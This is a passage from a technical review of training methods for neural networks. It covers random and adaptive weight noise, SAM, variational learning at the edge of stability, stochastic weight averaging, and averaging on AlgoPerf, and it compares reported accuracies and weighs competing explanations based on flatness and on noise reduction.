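In *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2024) perturbed a trained ResNet-18 both randomly and with SAM. A random perturbation had to be roughly 100 times as long as SAM's to raise the training loss by the same amount. At a minimum of the loss, a random perturbation of length r raises the loss by about r²Tr(H)/(2d), and the worst one by r²λ_max/2. If SAM found the worst direction exactly, a factor of 100 would mean that the trace was about 1,100 times the largest eigenvalue. That is small compared with the 11 million weights, so most directions must be nearly flat.

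Such long perturbations make it harder to converge. Li and colleagues proved a bound on the average squared gradient of the original loss that contains the term 2β²σ²d, where β is the largest curvature. Further training does not shrink this term. Their remedy, "mixed" noise, averages a gradient at the perturbed weights with one at the unperturbed weights, which cuts the term to a quarter. They also tried "adaptive" noise, which is smaller for weights that have recently had large gradients.

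| Method | Gradients per step | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 | 78.10% | 76.62% |
| Random noise | 1 | 80.21% | 76.77% |
| Adaptive noise | 1 | 80.71% | 77.02% |
| SAM | 2 | 80.48% | 77.15% |
| Mixed noise | 2 | 81.18% | 77.82% |
| Mixed adaptive noise | 2 | 81.38% | 78.04% |

In these experiments, adaptive noise comes close to SAM's accuracy with half the computation. Plain noise is less reliable. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 96.01% accuracy, against 96.10% for SGD and 96.56% for SAM, and it did not improve a vision transformer's accuracy on either CIFAR dataset.

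The mixed methods can compute their two gradients in parallel, so with twice the hardware a step takes no longer than a step of SGD. But they compute the two gradients on different batches, which doubles the number of images processed per step. Li and colleagues note that ImageNet models are typically under-trained, so the extra data alone might help. They did not report an SGD run with the same amount of computation, so we cannot tell how much of the ImageNet gain came from the noise.

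Their measurements of flatness conflict. In plots of the loss around networks trained on CIFAR-10, the solutions from plain and adaptive noise looked flatter than SAM's, but their largest Hessian eigenvalues, which measure sharpness, were much larger. They were also less accurate. SAM's success is hard to attribute to a flatter loss over the whole training set. When Li and colleagues computed SAM's uphill move on one batch and its final gradient on another, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.48% to 78.30%, almost back to SGD's level.

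### Variational learning and the edge of stability

Variational learning trains a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single set of values. If the distribution is a Gaussian with a fixed spread, training adjusts only its centre, and the method is the same as training with weight noise. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (June 2025) uses the instability of the training steps, rather than the trace penalty, to explain why variational learning favours flat solutions.

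On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges if the curvature in any direction is above 2/η, as in the ravine ½(100a² + b²) when η is above 0.02. When a deep network is trained on the full dataset at a constant learning rate, however, its sharpness (the largest Hessian eigenvalue) typically rises to about 2/η and stays near that value while the loss keeps falling unevenly, a regime called the edge of stability. The weights avoid diverging because the curvature varies across weight space, and growing oscillations push them towards regions where it is lower. The learning rate therefore limits the sharpness to about 40 for η = 0.05 and 10 for η = 0.2.

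Weight noise lowers this ceiling. Suppose that the weights are at a distance m from the minimum along one direction, and that each step averages the gradients from N draws of noise. The gradient is then hm plus an error with variance h²σ²/N. Working out the expected loss after one step shows that it falls only if

h < (2/η) / (1 + σ²/(N·m²)).

With one draw and m = σ, the ceiling is half of 2/η. With four draws it is 80% of 2/η.

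The ravine ½(100a² + b²) has fixed curvature. With η = 0.019, the ordinary ceiling is about 105, just above the curvature of 100 along a. Noise scatters a until its variance reaches 19σ². Putting m² = 19σ² into the formula gives a ceiling of exactly 100, so on average the loss stops falling. The weights remain scattered around the minimum without diverging. In a network, by contrast, the curvature can fall, and the paper's hypothesis is that the largest eigenvalue hovers around the lowered ceiling.

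The experiments trained a multilayer perceptron, ResNet-20 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, using squared error and full batches. In all three, weight noise led to a lower top eigenvalue and higher test accuracy than gradient descent. The perceptron's top eigenvalue closely followed the predicted ceiling at several learning rates and noise levels, and ResNet-20 behaved similarly. More noise gave flatter solutions, although some of the noisiest runs diverged. Noise with occasional very large values flattened the solutions further.

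Using fewer draws per step also gave flatter solutions. The number of draws doesn't change the smoothed loss, so the extra flatness must come from the randomness of the steps, which Zhang, Li and Ju had tried to reduce. Here that randomness helps lower the largest eigenvalue, a different measure of sharpness from the trace.

The experiments show that noise flattens the solution at a given learning rate, but they don't show whether it does better than gradient descent with a well-chosen higher learning rate. Raising the learning rate also lowers the ceiling on curvature, since doubling η halves 2/η. Full-batch gradient descent is also a weak baseline because it lacks the batch noise of ordinary training. A lower ceiling could slow training, since a network whose curvature did not adapt would need smaller steps.

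IVON, a more practical version of variational learning, also learns how much noise to add to each weight. In perceptrons it stayed below the ceiling that applies to Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* cites 2024 work by Shen and colleagues in which GPT-2 predicted unseen text better when pretrained from scratch with IVON than with AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models. IVON rescales its steps as well as its noise, so the noise may account for only part of the improvement.

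### Robustness to noise and accuracy without it

Interest has returned in the imprecise analogue circuits that Murray and Edwards had in mind, because they could save energy. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose weights are still noisy in use. A network can tolerate errors in its weights without performing any better on new data when its weights are exact, so they measured both abilities. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with noise that scales with the largest weight in each filter. Each figure below averages three trained networks, and the noisy tests used ten draws of noise.

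| Training method | Exact weights | Test noise 0.03 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 79.31% | 71.95% | 47.09% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.03 | 78.96% | 75.82% | 52.57% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.05 | 78.69% | 76.26% | 56.55% |
| Random noise, σ = 0.08 | 77.05% | 75.15% | 61.36% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 81.15% | 75.27% | 53.61% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 80.27% | 76.82% | 52.93% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.8 | 72.34% | 66.98% | 19.02% |

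Training with the strongest random noise raised accuracy by 14 points under heavy test noise but lowered it by more than two points with exact weights. None of the random noise levels tried in training improved accuracy with exact weights. SAM with a small ρ improved accuracy both with exact weights and under test noise, and it was the best choice when the test noise was light.

Li and colleagues had found a gain of 2.1 points from random noise with the same type of network and the same dataset, but they scaled the noise differently and increased it gradually during training. A benefit that depends on such details is hard to attribute to weight noise in general.

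During ordinary training with SGD, accuracy with exact weights rose until the run converged, but accuracy under test noise peaked earlier and then declined. Late in training, the network was therefore getting better on new images while becoming more sensitive to random changes in its weights. If flatness in this average sense governed performance on new data, the two accuracies should have moved together.

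Jacobson and colleagues then asked whether noise makes training easier or leads to solutions that carry over better to new images. They compared accuracy under weight noise on training and test images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. At every level of noise, the network trained with σ = 0.08 had the highest training loss but the best test accuracy. Since it fitted the training images worse than the other networks did, its advantage on new images must have come from better generalisation.

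This agrees with a bound they derived from PAC-Bayes theory. The bound caps the test loss under one level of noise at the training loss under a higher level, plus a term that shrinks as the training noise grows. Training with more noise than one expects in use can therefore help. On CIFAR-100 with test noise of 0.07, training at 0.08 gave 61.36% accuracy and training at 0.07 gave 59.39%. With test noise of 0.02, the advantage of extra training noise was only 0.01 points, far less than the variation between networks.

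Both SAM and random noise made the gradients smaller throughout training. With a large ρ, SAM's gradients became so small that training barely progressed. Jacobson and colleagues explain that strong perturbations quickly lead the weights into flat regions, where the gradients are small even though the loss is still high. Perturbing the weights can therefore leave training stuck on a plateau, even though people often recommend it for escaping plateaus.

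They reasoned that this does the most harm early in training, when the learning rate is high, so they started the perturbations at zero and gradually increased them. Murray and Edwards had done the reverse, lowering the noise as the error shrank. With test noise of 0.07, the gradual increase raised accuracy from 61.36% to 65.27% for random noise and from 53.61% to 60.24% for SAM. It also helped SAM fit the training data, raising its training accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet under noise of 0.05 from 13% to 52%.

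Simulations of two kinds of analogue memory gave similar results. On resistive memory, which has large errors, SGD scored 65.6%, SAM at best 68.4% and gradually increased random noise 74.3%. On a type of flash memory with small errors, SGD scored 79.3%, compared with 80.8% for SAM and 78.9% for random noise, both with a gradual increase. So random noise did not improve a network whose weights were nearly exact, even with a gradual increase.

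Quantisation, which rounds weights to save memory, also introduces errors. *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated* (2025) prepares networks for quantisation by training them with noise from a modelled distribution. If that distribution has a non-zero mean, the noise shifts the minimum, so the method perturbs the weights by the difference between the current draw and the previous one. This resembles Anti-PGD, but here the weights return to their unperturbed values after each gradient computation, so the difference acts as ordinary weight noise with twice the variance of a single draw. The paper's claim that a zero mean ensures convergence to a flat minimum of the original loss is too strong, because zero-mean noise can also move the minimum, as it does in the rippled bowl.

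### Fine-tuning with Flat-LoRA

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a new task. To save memory, people often use LoRA, which leaves each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Noise in A and B explores only a small part of the full weight space. A solution can be flat with respect to A and B and still be sharp when the combined weights W + BA change in other directions. In *Flat-LoRA* (2025), Li, He and colleagues therefore add the noise to the combined matrix and train A and B to minimise

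E[L(W + BA + ε)].

Adding random noise ε to the weights takes one gradient per step, whereas SAM takes two. Storing ε would use as much memory as a full set of weights, so the method stores only the random seed and regenerates the noise when it needs to remove it. The reported results were better than with ordinary LoRA on tasks that include mathematical reasoning and coding.

*Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* also cites gains from using variational learning for low-rank fine-tuning of Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. Accuracy improved by 2.8%, and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, improved by 4.6%. Fine-tuning may suit weight noise because it skips the early phase of training, when Jacobson and colleagues expect perturbations to do the most harm.

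### Speed at equal computation

These studies show that weight noise improves final accuracy in some settings, but none shows that it speeds up training once the learning rate is tuned for each method and computation is equal. Li and colleagues, for instance, searched for the best σ and ρ but started nearly every comparison from the same learning rate.

Sung and colleagues came closest to a fair test of speed. They compared training schedules for ResNet-20 that each took about as much computation as 175 ordinary epochs, counting an epoch with two-sided noise as two ordinary epochs.

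| Schedule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 175 epochs without noise | 92.17% | 68.26% |
| 87 epochs with noise | 91.70% | 67.89% |
| 125 epochs without noise, then 25 with | 92.33% | 69.32% |
| 75 epochs without noise, then 50 with | 92.55% | 69.57% |

Adding noise throughout training lowered accuracy, but adding it only in the later stages raised accuracy. Early in training, the runs with and without noise improved at a similar rate per epoch, but each epoch with noise took about twice as much computation.

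One result from Wen and colleagues does look like a speed-up. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, on ImageNet with a batch size of 16,384. After 60 epochs, accuracy was 47.64% without noise and 52.53% with the filter-scaled version of SmoothOut. Without noise, training for 120 epochs reached 54.24%. But an ordinary run with a batch size of 256 reached 56.15% in 60 epochs, so the noise recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost to the large batch.

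## Experiments that average weights in image classifiers

Image classifiers normally finish training with learning-rate annealing, which already removes most of the scatter in the weights. Weight averaging therefore has to beat an annealed run to be worth using. In 2018, Izmailov and colleagues reported that their method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), did so on every network they tried, and they attributed the improvement to flatter solutions. Later researchers have reproduced many of the gains but have also suggested other explanations.

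### The SWA algorithm

SWA changes only the last part of a training run:

1. Train the network as usual, with annealing, for all or about three-quarters of the normal number of epochs.
2. Continue with SGD at a constant or cyclical learning rate. In each cycle, the rate falls in a straight line and then jumps back to its highest value.
3. Once per epoch, or at the lowest rate of each cycle, add the current weights w to the running mean: w̄ ← (nw̄ + w)/(n + 1), where n is the number of weight settings already in the mean.
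4. After the last epoch, run the training data through the averaged network once to compute its batch-normalisation statistics.

Large steps in the second stage keep the weights moving around the basin. A constant learning rate explores more of it, while a cyclical rate gives more accurate individual checkpoints. The best rate was usually between the highest and lowest rates of the ordinary schedule. For a Wide ResNet, a variant of ResNet with more channels per layer, the ordinary schedule lowered the rate from 0.1 to 0.001, and SWA used 0.01.

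The last stage computes the averaged network's batch normalisation values. Batch normalisation subtracts a signal's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and a finished network uses values stored during training. The averaged network has no stored values because it processed no data during training. Averaging the checkpoints' stored values would not work. Suppose a unit adds up two independent signals of standard deviation 1, with weights (1, 0) at one checkpoint and (0, 1) at another. Its output has a standard deviation of 1 at both checkpoints, but only 0.71 with the mean weights (½, ½). Dividing by 1 would leave the signal 29% too small.

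SWA adds little overhead to training. It stores a second copy of the weights, which increases total memory use by roughly 10%, and computes one weighted sum per epoch.

### Accuracy at equal and unequal budgets

Izmailov and colleagues compared SWA with annealed SGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They defined each network's budget as the number of epochs after which ordinary training stopped improving the network, and switched to SWA after about three-quarters of that budget. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

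| Data and network | SGD | SWA, same budget | SWA, 1.5 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.55% | 73.91% | 74.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 78.49% | 79.77% | 80.35% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 80.82% | 81.46% | 82.15% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.25% | 93.59% | 93.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 95.28% | 95.56% | 95.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 96.18% | 96.45% | 96.79% |

With equal training budgets, SWA gained between 0.6 and 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and about 0.3 on CIFAR-10. The paper's introduction reports larger gains of over 1.3 and over 0.4 points, respectively, but these depend on extra epochs.

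On ImageNet, SWA started from fully trained networks and trained them for up to 10 more epochs. Accuracy rose from 76.15% to 76.97% for ResNet-50, from 78.31% to 78.94% for ResNet-152 and from 77.65% to 78.44% for DenseNet-161. There was no control run with the same amount of extra ordinary training, so these gains of 0.6 to 0.8 points combine the effects of averaging and further training.

In one experiment, a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05. Individual checkpoints stayed at about 65% accuracy, but the mean of the weights from epoch 140 onwards reached 81.7%. The checkpoints therefore lay around a much better point, and bouncing around it lowered their accuracy by about 17 points. The result is weaker evidence for the value of averaging, because annealing alone would recover nearly 16 of those points. The annealed Wide ResNet reached 80.82%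 in 200 epochs.

Izmailov and colleagues also tried an exponential moving average of the weights from ordinary SGD with a falling learning rate. It performed about as well as the final weights, as expected if a short average has mostly the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

### What the loss plots show about width

The evidence for flatness came from two kinds of plot. For the first, Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-100, drew 10 random directions and moved away from the SGD and SWA solutions along each of them. The training loss and the test error both rose much more slowly around the SWA solution. (One sentence in the paper gives SGD the lower test error at the starting point, but the tables show the reverse.)

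Random rays measure something close to an average over all directions. In a network with a million weights, a random step of length 1 moves only about 0.001 along any direction fixed in advance. Ten rays will therefore tend to give similar results, and all of them can miss a few very steep directions. They can also miss a direction that lowers the test error. The error rose along every random ray from the SGD solution, although moving towards the SWA solution would have lowered it.

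The other plot shows training loss and test error along the straight line through the SGD and SWA solutions, for ResNet-164 and VGG-16. The SGD solution lies close to where the training loss rises steeply, and the SWA solution lies nearer the middle of the low region. The two curves are slightly shifted relative to each other, so a point near the edge of the low region on one can be well up the slope on the other. This is the asymmetric valley that He and colleagues later analysed.

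A minimum can look wider from a point near its middle than from one near its edge, even if the curvature at the middle is no lower. Suppose the loss has a level floor from −1 to 1 and walls of slope 10 on both sides. The curvature is zero at both 0 and 0.9. Moving 0.5 in either direction from 0 leaves the loss unchanged. Moving 0.5 from 0.9 leaves it unchanged in one direction and raises it by 4 in the other, an average increase of 2. SGD's weights may be off-centre in a great many directions at once, so even random rays from them could run into walls.

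In a quadratic bowl, the rays would show no difference on average, because the slope at an off-centre point lowers the loss along a ray as often as it raises it. The difference Izmailov and colleagues found is therefore evidence that the basin is not a quadratic bowl, but it does not show that SWA found a different, flatter minimum. They wrote that SWA's solution is "in the same basin of attraction" as SGD's and that SWA's training loss is often slightly higher. They concluded that SWA's solution is probably not a local minimum of the training loss, and explained that "optima" in their title means solutions.

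Kaddour and colleagues measured curvature directly by computing the largest Hessian eigenvalue on each training batch and taking the median. They did this for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and a graph network that summarises computer code. They scored the graph network by F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Method | Wide ResNet | Code network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 673 | 16.65 |
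| SWA | 265 | 16.79 |
| SAM | 237 | 11.31 |
| Average of SAM's weights | 117 | 9.96 |

On the image network, averaging moved the weights to a point of much lower curvature within the same basin. On the code network, the largest eigenvalue hardly changed, yet the F1 score rose from 15.73 to 16.56. Averaging therefore doesn't need to lower the largest eigenvalue to help.

### The case for variance reduction

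The main rival explanation is that averaging cancels noise in the weights, as in the classical theory. In *Stochastic Weight Averaging Revisited*, Guo, Jin and Liu (2022) tried to separate the effects of three parts of SWA: how far SGD had converged before the second stage, the high learning rate in that stage, and the averaging itself. They removed weight decay and momentum (which adds part of the previous steps to each new one) so that neither would obscure the result.

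When SGD had already converged, neither the high learning rate nor the averaging clearly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The results were very different when the first stage was cut to 30 epochs, too few for convergence. Other experiments ran SWA two or three times, each time starting from the previous average, with the same total number of steps as a single run.

| Network, CIFAR-100 | Before SWA | SWA once | Twice | Three times |
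|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.57% | 65.98% | 68.10% | 68.54% |
| ResNet-164 | 68.00% | 75.62% | 76.64% | 76.75% |
| Wide ResNet | 75.33% | 80.59% | 81.20% | 81.00% |

The jump after the first column overstates what averaging did, because that column gives accuracy when SWA began and the later figures include more training. Single checkpoints from the second stage were far more accurate than the starting point, and averaging added a further gain. On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues tested VGG-16 and the three networks that Izmailov and colleagues had used. Individual checkpoints improved there too, and averaging helped every network except VGG-16. Further training therefore probably accounts for part of the original ImageNet gains.

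Restarting from the average is a fairer comparison because the total amount of training stays the same. Restarting improved the unconverged networks by up to 2.6 points, and the solutions looked flatter along the line joining them to the SWA solution. With converged networks, it did not lead to flatter points. Restarting from an average every 20 epochs put training well ahead of ordinary SGD early on, but the two finished level. Unlike SWA, these methods continue training from the average, so they change the path of training as well as the choice of final weights.

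If a network converges until it fits its training examples almost exactly, the gradient of every batch is close to zero and the weights barely move, even at a high learning rate, so averaging has no scatter to remove. Without momentum or weight decay, a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-10 converged to 89.24% accuracy, and SWA gave 89.17%. The journal version, *Stochastic Weight Averaging Revisited* (2023), adds that momentum can keep a converged run oscillating because it carries over earlier, larger steps. That could explain why runs with momentum end up near the edge of a basin.

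These experiments show that SWA's benefit depends on the state of the run, but they do not rule out effects of averaging beyond variance reduction. The converged networks were unusual, since the same type of ResNet reached over 95% with momentum and weight decay in the experiments by Izmailov and colleagues. Under normal settings, full convergence does not always remove the benefit. After a full budget of ordinary training, SWA raised the accuracy of a PyramidNet, another large image network, from 83.41% to 84.16% on CIFAR-100, although this took another half budget of training.

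The direct evidence for variance reduction is also weak. Guo and colleagues point out that the average was always more accurate than the worst checkpoint in it, but we would expect that under almost any account of averaging, including the one based on flatness.

They also looked for cases in which SWA fails. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, using SWA for the last 30 of 300 epochs lowered a graph network's accuracy from 89% to 84%. Fine-tuning a language model to recognise paraphrases gave 87.98% accuracy with SGD and 87.50% with SWA. But SWA did better in five of six other graph-classification tests, so graph data alone can't explain the failures. The journal version concludes from the lower accuracies that SWA had not found wider solutions in these cases, but this assumes the disputed claim that wider solutions are more accurate.

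### A quadratic model from 2026

The dispute remains open. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, describe both explanations and base their own analysis on noise around a quadratic minimum. The Hessian is the same everywhere in this model, so averaging cannot find a flatter point, and they ask how much averaging can still achieve.

Their calculation extends the single valley of the classical theory to every direction of a classifier. Near a minimum that fits the data well, the cross-entropy loss has a convenient property: the covariance of the gradient noise is approximately equal to the Hessian. Steep directions are therefore also the noisy ones. For small steps and one example per batch, single weights then have an excess loss of about ηh/4 in a direction of curvature h. The mean of T steps has an excess loss of about 1/(2T), whatever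 the curvature. Adding up all the directions, averaging divides the excess loss by about

ηT·Tr(H)/(2N),

where N is the number of directions in which the run has had time to settle. Averaging therefore helps more in a sharper basin, because there is more noise to remove.

Huang and colleagues tested the quadratic approximation by training a small network to imitate another whose weights they knew, which let them compute the Hessian at the exact minimum. The true loss closely followed the approximation as the weights returned towards that minimum. This supports the approximation under favourable conditions, since the network was small and started close to a perfect solution.

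They also derived a prediction unrelated to flatness. If the training data include every image in four orientations, a 90° rotation should not change the network's output. Part of the noise in the weights breaks this symmetry, and the theory predicts that averaging removes that part especially well. In a simulation with four rotations, the loss from broken symmetry should fall by a factor at least 1.31 times the factor by which the total loss falls. With enough averaging, the measured ratio of these two factors levelled off above 1.31. On real images, the ratio was consistently above 1 for several kinds of network.

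Noise cancellation can therefore produce measurable benefits without changing the curvature. But a model that assumes constant curvature cannot rule out flattening where the curvature varies. The model also omits the difference between the training and test surfaces, on which the argument for flatness depends.

### Averaging a run that has already annealed

Noise cancellation should matter least after annealing, when the final weights have nearly stopped fluctuating. Kaddour and colleagues provide a useful test because their version of SWA keeps the ordinary learning-rate schedule, which followed a cosine decay in their supervised image tasks. They averaged the weights from the later part of the run and compared the result with the final weights of the same kind of run, so neither method had extra training.

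Averaging the weights over the last 40% of training beat the final weights of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 by 1.62 points, with a standard error of 0.06. This gain is easier to explain by the line plots, in which the final weights lie close to a steep wall and averaging moves them away from it, than by the cancelling of noise around a quadratic minimum. Annealing should already have removed most of that noise. Izmailov and colleagues also reported a slightly higher training loss for the averaged weights, which also fits the steep-wall explanation, because in a symmetrical bowl the better-centred point would have the lower training loss.

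Ensembling offers another explanation. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, whose individual errors partly cancel. Let f(wᵢ) be the prediction of checkpoint i and Δᵢ its displacement from the mean weights w̄. To first order,

f(wᵢ) ≈ f(w̄) + ∇f(w̄)·Δᵢ.

The checkpoints' displacements from their average w̄ add up to zero, so averaging the predictions removes the first-order term and leaves f(w̄), with an error of second order in the displacements. If the checkpoints are close together, a single network with averaged weights makes almost the same predictions as the whole ensemble.

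Izmailov and colleagues compared weight averaging with ensembling on a ResNet-164, using checkpoints from a cyclical schedule. Consecutive checkpoints gave the same label to at most 87.33% of the test images, but the averaged network agreed with the ensemble on 95.26%. On CIFAR-100, SWA reached 79.77% at the normal budget, and a comparable ensemble reached 79.84%. Averaging could therefore improve predictions on new images by cancelling the checkpoints' different mistakes, even if the training loss rises slightly. The experiments don't separate this effect from the benefit of a more central position, because averaging produces both.

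Averaging does not always beat annealing. The Wide ResNet that gained 1.62 points on CIFAR-100 lost 0.05 on CIFAR-10. In another test by Kaddour and colleagues, averaging improved a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 by only 0.13 points with standard image augmentation, but by 3.03 with the more elaborate AutoAugment policy. They also tried the original form of SWA with standard augmentation, holding the learning rate at 0.05 for the last quarter of training. This scored 0.66 points lower than averaging the annealed run, and about half a point lower than not averaging. A different constant rate might have done better, but the high learning rate is not the source of every gain.

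### SWA and SAM on 42 tasks

SAM is also designed to find flat solutions, but each step takes twice as much computation. Kaddour and colleagues compared SWA with SAM on 42 tasks involving images, language and graphs, and also tried averaging the weights from a SAM run. They tuned SWA's starting time and SAM's radius on validation data and took most other settings from earlier work. They ran each experiment at least three times. The scores below use different measures, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

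| Task and network | Ordinary | SWA | SAM | Averaged SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 80.93 | +1.62 | +1.82 | +2.24 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 92.77 | −0.12 | +0.19 | +0.13 |
| Inference between sentences, RoBERTa | 87.41 | +0.08 | +0.39 | +0.35 |
| Properties of molecules, DeeperGCN | 25.65 | +1.90 | −0.13 | +1.34 |
| Missing citations, GCN | 79.52 | −0.05 | +1.32 | +1.50 |
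| Missing citations, GraphSAGE | 81.95 | +1.15 | −0.31 | +0.86 |

SWA improved results on 10 of the 12 graph tasks but was never the best method on the 10 language tasks, where SAM usually did better. On the citation data, changing only the kind of graph network reversed which method helped, so one can predict little from the type of data alone. Across all the tasks, the effects of the three methods ranged from a loss of 0.46 points to a gain of 2.60, and both extremes came from averaging SAM's weights.

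Averaging SAM's weights was still the most dependable choice. It beat the worse of SWA and SAM in 39 of 42 tasks, though that figure overstates its advantage because it only had to beat the weaker method. But it was often the best of the three, including on both networks for which Kaddour and colleagues measured curvature.

On both of those networks, SWA's solution was in the same basin as the ordinary one, while SAM's was in a different basin, separated by a high barrier. SAM's final weights could still lie near a steep side of their basin. Averaging moved them towards the middle, much as it does after SGD, which explains why the benefits of the two methods can add up.

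A small largest eigenvalue can also be misleading. On the code network, SAM ended at a saddle point, where the loss surface curves downwards in some directions. Its solution had a lower largest eigenvalue than SWA's but a higher training loss (0.178 compared with 0.066). The two solutions performed about equally well on new data.

Kaddour and colleagues examined several failures of SWA. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another, the averaged weights lay closer to a steep side of the loss surface than the ordinary solution did. They suggest that the optimiser may have gone around a sharp region, and that averaging put the weights back inside it. On a question-answering task, SWA reached a lower training loss than ordinary training but a higher test loss. In both cases, SWA's predictions were almost identical to those of the ordinary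 solution.

Neither SWA nor SAM improved a GraphSAGE network trained to predict protein functions. Along the lines between the solutions, the point with the lowest training loss bore little relation to the point with the lowest test loss. The shifted-surface argument for flatness applies only when the training and test loss surfaces have nearly the same shape, and they did not on this task.

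## Training-time benchmarks and language-model pretraining with averaged weights

AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for training algorithms, measures how long each method takes to reach a target score. This can show whether averaging saves time, which accuracy at a fixed budget can't. The target for each task, or workload, was set by heavily tuning four optimisers, so a new method can't look fast merely because it was compared with a poorly tuned one.

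### Reaching the AlgoPerf targets

Ajroldi and colleagues tested averaging on seven AlgoPerf workloads: click prediction, medical image reconstruction, ImageNet classification, prediction from graphs, translation, and speech recognition with two networks. Their baseline was NadamW, a relative of AdamW, with the best settings known for each workload. It used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate to zero along half a cosine wave. They then added LAWA or an EMA and tuned only the averaging.

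On average across the workloads, the averaged weights reached the target in 78% of the baseline's steps. Ajroldi and colleagues estimated that training the whole suite to its targets takes 636 GPU-hours with the baseline, 548 with LAWA and 540 with an EMA, a reduction of about 15%. This is smaller than the 22% reduction in steps, probably because the workloads that take the most GPU-hours dominate the total, whereas the average over steps counts each workload equally.

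Most experiments used a single baseline run, with checkpoints saved during training and averaged afterwards. Many averaging windows could then be tried without retraining, but the time savings are estimates. To get those savings in practice, one must know the target in advance, keep the average up to date during training and test it often enough to detect when it reaches the target.

The best window covered about 1% of the training budget, or the last 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run. Much shorter and much longer windows saved fewer steps, as the theory predicts. But a broad range of windows worked on every workload, especially on the graph and medical image tasks, which have long training runs.

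LAWA also reached the target first at every peak learning rate tested. It sped up training on the translation task even with Distributed Shampoo, a more elaborate optimiser that is already much faster than NadamW on AlgoPerf.

Averaging improved final quality much less. When both methods used the full budget, the averaged weights matched or slightly beat the baseline on every workload, with the clearest gain in translation. Averaging's large early lead shrank towards the end of training.

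Averaging did less well in the AlgoPerf competition. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports a speed-up over the baseline of 7.98% for one LAWA entry and −9.17% for an EMA version. Some of the difference may be because competitors had to specify one search space of settings for all workloads, whereas Ajroldi and colleagues could tune the window for each.

### What the saved steps consist of

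LAWA and EMA leave the training run unchanged, so they save steps only by making a good model available earlier. Suppose the baseline reaches its target 90% of the way through a cosine schedule, when the learning rate is 2.4% of its peak. An averaged model that needs 78% of those steps reaches the target about 70% of the way through, when the learning rate is still about 20% of its peak. The latest weights are still fluctuating at that point, and averaging cancels the fluctuations before annealing can. A schedule planned to end at the 70% mark would also have removed them by then.

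Ajroldi and colleagues checked this by comparing averages taken along one long run with separate runs on shorter schedules. The averaged weights closely tracked the shorter runs on all the architectures and datasets they considered, and this is how they explain the speed-up. They add that a more sophisticated annealing schedule could do better than averaging.

They also varied how far the learning rate fell while training a speech-recognition network. Averaging greatly improved the final score when the rate was not annealed, but barely changed it when the rate was annealed to zero.

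Averaging without annealing gave a worse final score than annealing on six of the seven workloads, even after heavy tuning of the average. The exception was medical image reconstruction, where results vary a great deal between runs. On click prediction and the graph task, averaging without annealing reached the target, but later than the annealed runs. One possible reason is that the equivalence between averaging and annealing becomes less exact as the averaging window gets longer.

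Ajroldi and colleagues measured scores and training steps but not curvature, and their explanation doesn't depend on a flatter minimum. Averaging saves time when the training length isn't known in advance, but otherwise a shorter schedule could save most of that time.

### Letting the average steer the run

Schedule-free training, which Defazio and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the average during training. It keeps a fast set of weights z and their average x, and computes each gradient at a point y between them. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) gives the general pattern:

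y = (1 − γ)z + γx

z ← z − ηg(y)

x ← (1 − c)x + cz

Here g(y) is the gradient at y, γ sets how close y is to the average x, and c is the share of the newest weights in that average. The final model is x. If γ is zero, x has no effect on training, as in LAWA, but otherwise it affects every later step.

The ravine ½(100a² + b²) shows why this might help. Suppose the learning rate is 0.019, γ = 0.9, the fast weights are at a = 1 and the average is at a = 0. An ordinary step would move a across the ravine to −0.9. The schedule-free method takes its gradient at a = 0.1, so the step is a tenth as long and a moves only to 0.81. Along the floor, if the fast weights and the average are both at b = 1, so is y, and the step has its full length. The method therefore damps movement only in directions where the fast weights differ from their average.

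According to *ScheduleFree+* (2026), the plain average converges very poorly when training neural networks, and computing gradients at the mixed point makes averaging competitive. The learning rate still needs a warm-up, a gradual rise at the start, but it doesn't have to fall afterwards, so one can stop or continue the run at any time.

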